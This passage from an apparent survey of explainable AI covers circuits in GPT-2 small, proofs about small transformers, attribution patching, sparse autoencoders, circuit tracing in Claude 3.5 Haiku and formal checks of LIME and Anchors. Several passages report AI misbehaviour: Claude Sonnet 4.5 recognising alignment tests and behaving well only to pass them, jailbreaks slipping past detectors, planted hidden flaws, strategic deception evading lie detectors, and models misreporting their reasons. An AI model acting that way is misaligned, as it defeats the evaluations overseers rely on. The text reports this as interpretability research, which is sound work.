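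The circuit also explains only part of the task it is named for. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at about 80%. The difference probably comes from the scoring, because comparing only the two names leaves out failures where the model chooses another word, such as "the" or "them".

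### A network that adds on a circle

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow more complete accounts. In a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues, a one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network represents each number as an angle, like a position on a clock with 113 hours. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. Their sum is 477.9°, which is the same direction as 117.9°, the position of 37. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using the identity

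cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

where w is 2π/113 times a whole number. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With w = 2π/113, the next number along would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds up scores for several values of w, which agree only at the right answer. Its performance survived when the researchers kept only the terms for five such values in its output, and collapsed when they removed those terms.

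This account is correct for the network they studied, but it doesn't apply to every network that learns the task. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and co-workers found that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights can lead to a different algorithm. Some networks averaged the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies close to the centre when the points are nearly opposite each other, so the signal is weak for those pairs. Some networks used both algorithms in parallel. Researchers could not have identified a network's algorithm from its answers alone.

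### Turning an account into a proof

Experiments on a circuit cover only the inputs that researchers try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used accounts of networks' mechanisms to prove lower bounds on accuracy across all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

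The head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so a number 10 below the largest gets roughly 1/230,000 as much attention.

Each proof combines a program that calculates a bound from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The proof's length is essentially the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Its result is exact, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

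A better account shortens the proof because it shows which inputs can be checked together. The structure of the attention head guarantees that the network gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right, each with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The order of the other numbers hardly affects the network's output, so the program can assume the worst order each time. A still shorter proof uses the steep rise in attention as numbers get larger. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that the program can assume the worst about all of them at once.

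| What the program does | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Checks combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, but combines worst cases naively | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplifies the direct path with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

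The direct path in the last row is the connection that bypasses the attention head. That program proves correct answers for only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, even though the networks get nearly all of them right.

The difference between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from a small algebraic trick. Suppose two parts of the calculation depend on the same number, and one adds 10 to a score whenever the other adds 0, so that they always total 10. A program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets a total of 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this underestimate by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part into the other before taking the worst case.

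Small unexplained errors are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 components each add an error of 0.1 in an unpredictable direction. The errors mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be right. But a proof can't rely on this cancellation unless the account explains why it happens. Without that explanation, the proof has to allow for a total error of 10, which is larger than the lead, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Over several layers, the possible errors can also multiply.

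Gross and colleagues met this problem even with one layer. They could replace the combined attention matrix with a very simple one and lose little, because the original's main component was about 600 times as large as the next. But when they simplified each of the matrices that make up the combined matrix and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a neural network. If so, the method may fail on large models even where people understand the main mechanism well.

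Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks that the simple attention rule fitted more closely. In the clearest case, the fit explained about 40% of the variation in tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, because a tight bound is evidence of accuracy and a short proof is evidence of simplicity. So far, grading seems a more realistic use than certification. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

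### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something different: that a circuit agrees with the full network, whether or not the network is accurate. For a circuit C in a network G, they require

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within ε of a chosen input

where δ is the largest difference they tolerate. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed both the same input and use a solver to bound the difference between the outputs. The solvers are of the kind that researchers use to prove that a set of features is sufficient.

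They compared this with the usual approach, which checks a circuit only on sampled inputs. Both methods remove components one at a time and leave a component out if the circuit still passes the check without it. The components were neurons for MNIST and image filters for the other datasets, which included TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding aircraft on the ground.

| Data | Components, sampling | Circuits that stay faithful, sampling | Components, proof | Seconds per circuit, proof |
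|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

All the circuits with proofs stay faithful throughout the neighbourhood, and on average they need at most about three more components than circuits tested only on samples. So a few missing components can make a circuit unreliable, and a test on samples may not reveal it. Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit.

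Whether a circuit is faithful also depends on the values researchers give the rest of the network. Hadad and colleagues also required circuits to stay faithful for any values the components outside them could take on inputs in a chosen region. Of the circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their averages, only 33% to 63% met this requirement. All the circuits found with proofs met it and were similar in size, but finding one for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes.

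Finding a minimal circuit is harder than finding a minimal set of features, because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network that combines its components by XOR, an operation that returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs x₂. One component computes x₂, so it is a faithful circuit by itself. Adding a component that computes x₁ makes the circuit unfaithful, and adding a second copy of that component makes it faithful again. Removing any one of these three components would make the circuit unfaithful, so it looks minimal when components are removed one at a time, even though both copies of x₁ could be removed together.

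Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under three conditions. The circuit must pass both of their tests, the region for the outside components must include the region for the inputs, and any mixture of values from that region must also be allowed. Removing components one at a time then gives a circuit with no unnecessary parts, though a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network.

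These guarantees cover only slight changes to the chosen images, a weakness they share with other proofs about small neighbourhoods. Hadad and colleagues also accept that current solvers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

### Whole systems and fragments

Some philosophers see a deeper difference between mechanistic work and the rest of explainable AI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, citing Kästner and Crook, contrast mechanistic work, which gives an organised account of a system, with "divide-and-conquer" methods, which explain a model only in specific contexts. They use a definition in which a mechanism performs its function through its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. A bank could collect LIME explanations for a million applicants and still not know how its model's parts work together, so it would have little basis for predicting what the model will do with an unusual applicant.

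But the circuit in GPT-2 small is also a fragment, covering one behaviour on sentences from 15 templates. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no conclusions about prompts outside the set tested, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka concede that most mechanistic research addresses only fragments of its goal. This reply seems right about what researchers have achieved in language models.

The fragments may still be easier to combine than local explanations of inputs, because they describe parts of the same network. Earlier researchers had described induction heads as continuing repeated sequences of text. Wang and colleagues found induction heads in their circuit too, but there the heads signal where the repeated name first occurred. An account of a component in one task may therefore be incomplete or misleading in another, so researchers can't explain the whole network simply by adding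 up circuits.

Results may not carry over easily between models either. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the choice of name. Some of those heads attended to neither name, which suggests the larger model does the task in a more complicated way.

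## Explaining the inside of large language models

Researchers can patch every component of a small network exactly, but in large language models they have had to approximate. They estimate the effects of most interventions, study readable substitutes for parts of the model, and use other language models to describe what they find. Mechanistic findings, like LIME's explanations, may therefore hold for the approximation but not for the model.

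### Attribution patching

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at each position of a 17-token prompt takes 2,448 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from two ordinary forward passes and one backward pass. *SAGE* (2024) points out that the same three passes are also enough to estimate the effect of patching every connection between components.

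Let a be a component's value in one run, a + δ its value in the other, and M the output of interest, such as the logit difference between two names. The exact effect of the patch and the estimate are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · δ

Multiplying the slope ∇ₐM by δ assumes that M keeps changing at its starting rate all the way to the new value. Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way changes the logit difference by 2t − t². The rate at the start is 2, so the estimate is 2, but the full patch changes the logit difference by only 1.

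*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found errors of this kind in practice. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. In one extreme case, a plot of the output against t bent as it did in the example. The method still did well at finding circuits, which requires identifying the important connections but not measuring their effects accurately.

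Underestimates are more dangerous, because a researcher may discard a component that matters. *AtP* (2024) traces many of them to attention. An attention head turns its scores for earlier words into shares that add up to 1, and when one share is close to 1, small changes in the scores hardly affect it. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the first word's score is 8 points higher, which gives it 99.97% of the attention. If a patch puts the second word 8 points ahead instead, the first word's share falls to 0.03%. The linear estimate, which extrapolates from small changes, predicts a fall of only about half a percentage point. *AtP* fixes this by recalculating the attention shares exactly and approximating only the rest of the network, which adds less computation than two ordinary runs.

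That repair deals with the curvature of one component, but Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the individual neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

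Zhang and Wang instead add the term ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of M through the whole network. In the example, this term is −1, which brings the estimate of 2 down to the correct value. They also use it to calculate a reliability score:

|δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

The example scores 0.5. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can screen every component with ordinary attribution patching and correct only those with high scores. Each correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

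A few components may cause most of the error in attribution patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the error, and that a component's error on one set of prompts predicts its error on another well. Patching those few components exactly therefore removes much of the error with little extra computation. However, all these papers treat exact patching as the ground truth, so even a perfect correction would miss whatever exact patching misses, such as a component's importance when backup heads hide it.

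### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons have no single clear meaning, and faster patching doesn't solve this problem. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate these concepts. In this research, a "feature" is a pattern of internal activity, not an input such as an applicant's income.

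An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations x of one layer from a long list of features, few of which are active at once. In a common form,

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity. For example, a layer of two neurons might have activations 0.6 and 0.8, and an SAE's features might point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly from the first two features, with a total activity of 1.4, or from the third alone, with an activity of 1. The second term favours using the third feature, which may correspond to a single concept that the network represents across both neurons.

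The penalty also makes the reconstruction worse. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the third feature is 0.95 instead of 1, which leaves 5% of the activation unexplained. More is left unexplained when the SAE has no feature for a concept at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

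Amplifying a feature shows whether it has any effect. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature influences the output, but not that "Golden Gate Bridge" fully describes the feature.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a harder test. They tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The test included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the detectors' training data. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations, was almost perfect even on these new jailbreaks. A detector limited to one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the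 new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objects that even an SAE that captured every concept perfectly might fail this test, because a detector that uses few concepts need not generalise better than one that uses many. This is a fair objection to the comparison with 20 features, but it applies less to another of the team's results. A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations. The probe trained on the reconstruction could use any number of features, so the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct probably contained information about harmful intent.

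The SAE did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have learned that difference instead of harmfulness. They think they could plausibly have found the fault without SAEs, given more time.

### Replacement models and circuit tracing

An SAE lists the concepts active at one layer but doesn't show how the model computes one from another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) address this by building a replacement model, which substitutes more readable parts for the original's MLP layers. They train a "cross-layer transcoder", whose features read the model's internal state at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature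 activity.

Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and the error was 21.7%.

When the small model's replacement ran on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, the replacement is too inaccurate to stand in for the original.

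Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder missed, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because these corrections guarantee it. In the same way, a bank could make any explanation of a credit score add up by including a line for "other factors".

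With these values fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of the earlier feature and w_(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the later one. The effects on a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can trace an output back step by step. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. Its sums are exact, but they describe the corrected replacement model, and the error nodes have no explanation.

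Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so researchers remove the less important parts. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show how much this reduces completeness, which is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
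| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting keeps 55 nodes. Researchers then group related features by hand and usually publish a diagram with far fewer boxes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin alone would not produce the capital of California.

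The researchers also found signs that the model plans ahead when writing verse. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, it activated features for possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", and changing these features altered the ending. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for the planned words.

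Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the cases they describe are successes. They write that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures have known causes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, because the method takes attention as given. Earlier work on induction heads did explain that the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

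When a request to write malware was spelled with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may give a false answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

Features don't always match the concepts people look for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no single feature for saying that word was active on all of them. Larger transcoders reconstruct the model better, but their features tend to be more specific, so people have to group more of them together.

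Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models, but preparing a model for it still takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues write that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they consider it infeasible for frontier models. As with a learned explainer, most of the computation happens before the first explanation.

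### Does the replacement work like the original?

Rudin's objection to surrogates also applies to replacement models, since two models can give the same output for different reasons. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder with no error on its training data might still use different mechanisms from the original model, and might go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

In a study of the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" that used a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder merges such repeated steps, which makes the graph easier to read but hides the reinforcement. If the original model works through the longer chain, the simpler graph misrepresents its mechanism.

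Researchers can check parts of a graph by experimenting on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a useful guide to which interventions will have large effects.

They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions score 1). The differences built up over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. Larger transcoders made this worse. We can therefore be more confident in a short step in a graph than in a long chain.

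Some of these experiments are weaker tests than they look. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

Showing that a mechanism is absent is much harder than showing that it is present. If a graph contains a Texas feature, researchers can change that feature in the original model and see what happens. But they have nothing to change when a search of the replacement model finds no mechanism for deception, and the mechanism may still lie in the error nodes or in attention. Barez and colleagues conclude that such a search shows only that nobody found the mechanism in the replacement. They suggest training replacement models to respond to interventions as the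 original does, and looking for a mathematical limit on how far two models' computations can differ at a given reconstruction error.

### Machine-written descriptions of features

Nobody can read examples for 30 million features, so researchers use language models to label them. Bills and co-workers introduced the standard procedure in 2023 for individual neurons. One language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "Python code related to file input and output". Another model receives only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of new text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

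The choice of example text can make a wrong description of a feature look right. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Based on examples of text, they had first thought it responded to any sum ending in 5. Both descriptions fit the examples equally well if every sum ending in 5 in them adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

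Testing all the cases would expose the mistake. There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, and 10 of them give a sum ending in 5. If the feature is fully active on two pairs (6 + 9 and 9 + 6) and inactive on the rest, the wrong description's correlation with its activity is only 0.43, while the right one's is 1. Researchers can run every case for arithmetic but not for a feature related to refusing requests, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels for such features to be much less reliable.

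An average score can also misrepresent a set of features. Suppose an SAE has 990 rare features whose explanations each score 0.8, and 10 common features whose explanations each score 0.1. Each rare feature is active on one token in 10,000, and each common feature on one token in 10. The plain average is 0.79, but the average weighted by how often the features are active is 0.16, because the badly described features account for most of the activity. Smith and colleagues propose such a weighting.

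Barez and colleagues warn that a single model used to describe features can repeat the same mistake in every description. They recommend that human experts review a random sample of the descriptions, for example 5%, without knowing which ones have passed automatic checks. For 30 million features, that would be 1.5 million descriptions, so reviewers would need a much smaller sample. Barez and colleagues also recommend testing some descriptions by intervention, since a description can predict when a feature is active without explaining how the feature affects the output.

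### Diagnosis within years, or the wrong kind of explanation

In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei considers the work urgent because AI is advancing quickly and developers can't rule out deception by testing behaviour alone.

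Amodei cites an exercise as evidence of progress. One team gave a model a hidden flaw, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Marks, who worked on such an exercise, reports that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. So the exercise shows that people can find some planted flaws, but it is weaker evidence that they need to look inside the model to find them.

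Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the whole approach is probably mistaken. Large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including rare cases that follow no simple rule and are often the dangerous ones.

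Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer "representation engineering", in which researchers study and change patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits behind them.

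*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, responds to the argument that large models are too big to understand. It says that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. Access to every weight does make experiments much easier, but it doesn't make the resulting explanation short. Size therefore remains a strong objection to the goal of a complete account that one person could grasp. It is a weaker objection to a limited claim, such as that Haiku represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin", because researchers can test that claim without explaining the rest of the model.

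### Pragmatic and ambitious research

After their results on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, though they expected to keep using SAEs as one tool among others. Later in 2025, their team at Google DeepMind set out a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under this approach, researchers judge methods by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. They start with the simplest method that might work, such as a prompt or a linear probe, and try something more complex only if it fails.

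The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

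This result supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for higher-level methods almost as much as it supports Google DeepMind's. It also shows the drawbacks of partial understanding. Subtracting a direction may have side effects, and DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to check whether the new behaviour is what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test.

The DeepMind team doubts complete reverse engineering because the reconstruction error of SAEs and similar methods shows no sign of disappearing, backup components make experiments harder to interpret, and models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools. Wiblin reports in an introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, a member of the team and one of the field's founders, that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. The team still regards ambitious work as one of several approaches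 worth pursuing. Google DeepMind has since released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse language models, defends the goal of complete understanding in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He argues that when several explanations fit the same behaviour, knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. In the Sonnet case, for instance, a good account of the mechanism could show whether the steering had side effects. According to Barez and colleagues, he proposes starting with measures of faithfulness that current methods can meet, then adopting stricter ones as the methods improve.

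*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a programme judged by task results will end up pursuing scores at the expense of understanding. The DeepMind team recognises part of this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions and would do well on a benchmark while missing strategic deception. The team also counts making correct predictions about a model as a proxy task, so its programme can reward understanding as long as researchers choose tasks that require it.

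Marks disagrees with the ambitious programme on a different point, doubting that exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague version. He expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the vague version should be useful already. This seems right when researchers use interpretability to suggest hypotheses they can then test, but not when they use it to prove that a model lacks a certain kind of hidden mechanism, because a vague account could easily have missed it.

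Barez and colleagues compare these two programmes with four others in their survey of November 2026:

| Orientation | Main aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety measures without complete understanding | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account | Low | High |
| Developmental | Understanding how mechanisms form during training | Low | Unknown |
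| Across time | Predicting and shaping behaviour through training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Analysis by automated pipelines | Medium | Low |

The ratings are judgements, and ambitious work is rated "high" for what a complete account would offer, as its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. Introspective methods take little effort because anyone can ask a model to explain itself, but the model may make up a plausible answer or misreport its reasons. Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic work to teams that need safety measures soon, and ambitious work to those whose long-term goal is to guarantee that models won't behave harmfully.

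## How often approximate explanations misdescribe the model

To measure how often approximate explanations are wrong, researchers need to compare them with correct ones. They can use explanations that are logically guaranteed to be correct, at least for models that a solver can handle.

### Checking LIME and Anchors against every possible input

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to check explanations of boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. They treated each explanation as a claim that the features it names are enough to fix the prediction, and sorted the explanations into three classes:

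- **Optimistic:** another possible input matches the explanation but gets a different prediction.
- **Pessimistic:** the named features guarantee the prediction, but at least one of them is unnecessary.
- **Realistic:** the named features guarantee the prediction and none can be dropped, so they form an abductive explanation.

In one example, a small model that classifies animals labels a pit viper a reptile. Anchors returned four conditions for this prediction: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset also meets all four, but the model labels it an amphibian. The rule omits the tail, which the model uses to score amphibians, and it includes hair and teeth, which the model never uses. An explanation that guarantees the prediction needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

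For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained models with 50 trees per class on five datasets and explained every distinct case. LIME requires the user to set how many features it returns, so they used the number of features in an abductive explanation for the same case.

| Data | Cases | LIME, realistic | LIME, optimistic | LIME, pessimistic | Anchors, realistic | Anchors, optimistic | Anchors, pessimistic |
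|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 4,414 | 75.6% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Census income | 5,579 | 30.8% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 17.9% | 80.5% | 1.6% |
| COMPAS | 778 | 7.5% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 84.4% | 1.7% |
| Released prisoners | 3,696 | 1.3% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

The size of the guaranteed explanations probably accounts for much of the variation, because Anchors looks for short rules and does well when a short rule is true. On the Lending Club data, the guaranteed explanations contained 1.4 of the nine features on average, and Anchors named 1.3. On the German credit data, they contained 9.0 of the 21 features, and Anchors named 2.2.

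Ribeiro and colleagues didn't guarantee that LIME or Anchors would be correct for all inputs. They claimed only that LIME approximates the model near one case, and that an anchor holds for most inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. Ignatiev and colleagues find it unsurprising that most local explanations fail somewhere in the input space. Their test counts a rule as optimistic if it has any exception, whether it holds for 999 applicants in 1,000 or for only half of them. The 99.7% for German credit is therefore the share of rules with at least one exception, and it doesn't show how common the exceptions are.

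Marques-Silva (2023) argues in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that such sets of features can still mislead people by leaving out critical ones. The German credit results support him, since even the smallest guaranteed explanations contained 6.3 features on average, nearly three times as many as the explanations from Anchors. These results are good evidence against treating an anchor as the full reason for a decision, but they don't show that its stated precision is wrong.

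Checking an explanation took 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, so a bank with a model of this size could check every explanation before sending it. Repairing the faulty ones took longer, about eight seconds each on the German credit data.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

Some exceptions that a solver finds could never occur. In census data, for example, it might refute an explanation using a record of a person who is listed as a husband but has never married.

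In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) searched each training set for rules without exceptions, such as "every husband is married", and restricted the solver to inputs that obey them. They used 62 versions of 24 datasets and three types of model: decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees and binarised neural networks (whose weights take only two values).

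An explanation counted as correct if its features guaranteed the prediction, even if some were unnecessary. For LIME and SHAP, the explanation consisted of every feature whose score favoured the prediction. The table shows the average share of correct explanations before and after impossible inputs were excluded.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
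| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Adding rules that forbid certain combinations of features cut the share of incorrect anchors for boosted trees from 86% to 27%, so most of the errors depended on those combinations. The rules also shortened the formal explanations. On census income data, the smallest formal explanations for boosted trees shrank from an average of 5.0 features to 2.8, which makes it easier for a short heuristic explanation to be correct.

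SHAP's high scores are partly due to its long explanations, since a longer list of features is more likely to guarantee a prediction. Yu and colleagues found that the vast majority of correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features.

The new figures may also understate how often the explanations are wrong. Yu and colleagues found that the rules were about 99% accurate on average on new cases, but each dataset had nearly 2,000 rules. A real person could easily break one of them, and the solver would then not count that person as a counterexample. The rules can also fail to exclude impossible combinations, which would overstate the errors. So neither set of figures is an exact error rate for real people.

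### Disagreement between methods

Solvers can't check explanations of large models, so practitioners often compare several explanation methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

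Nearly all the interviewees thought that scores from different methods could not be compared directly, so Krishna and colleagues compared the top features, their order and their signs. Their simplest measure is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If two explanations share three of their top five features, for example, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

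One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that the study's median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

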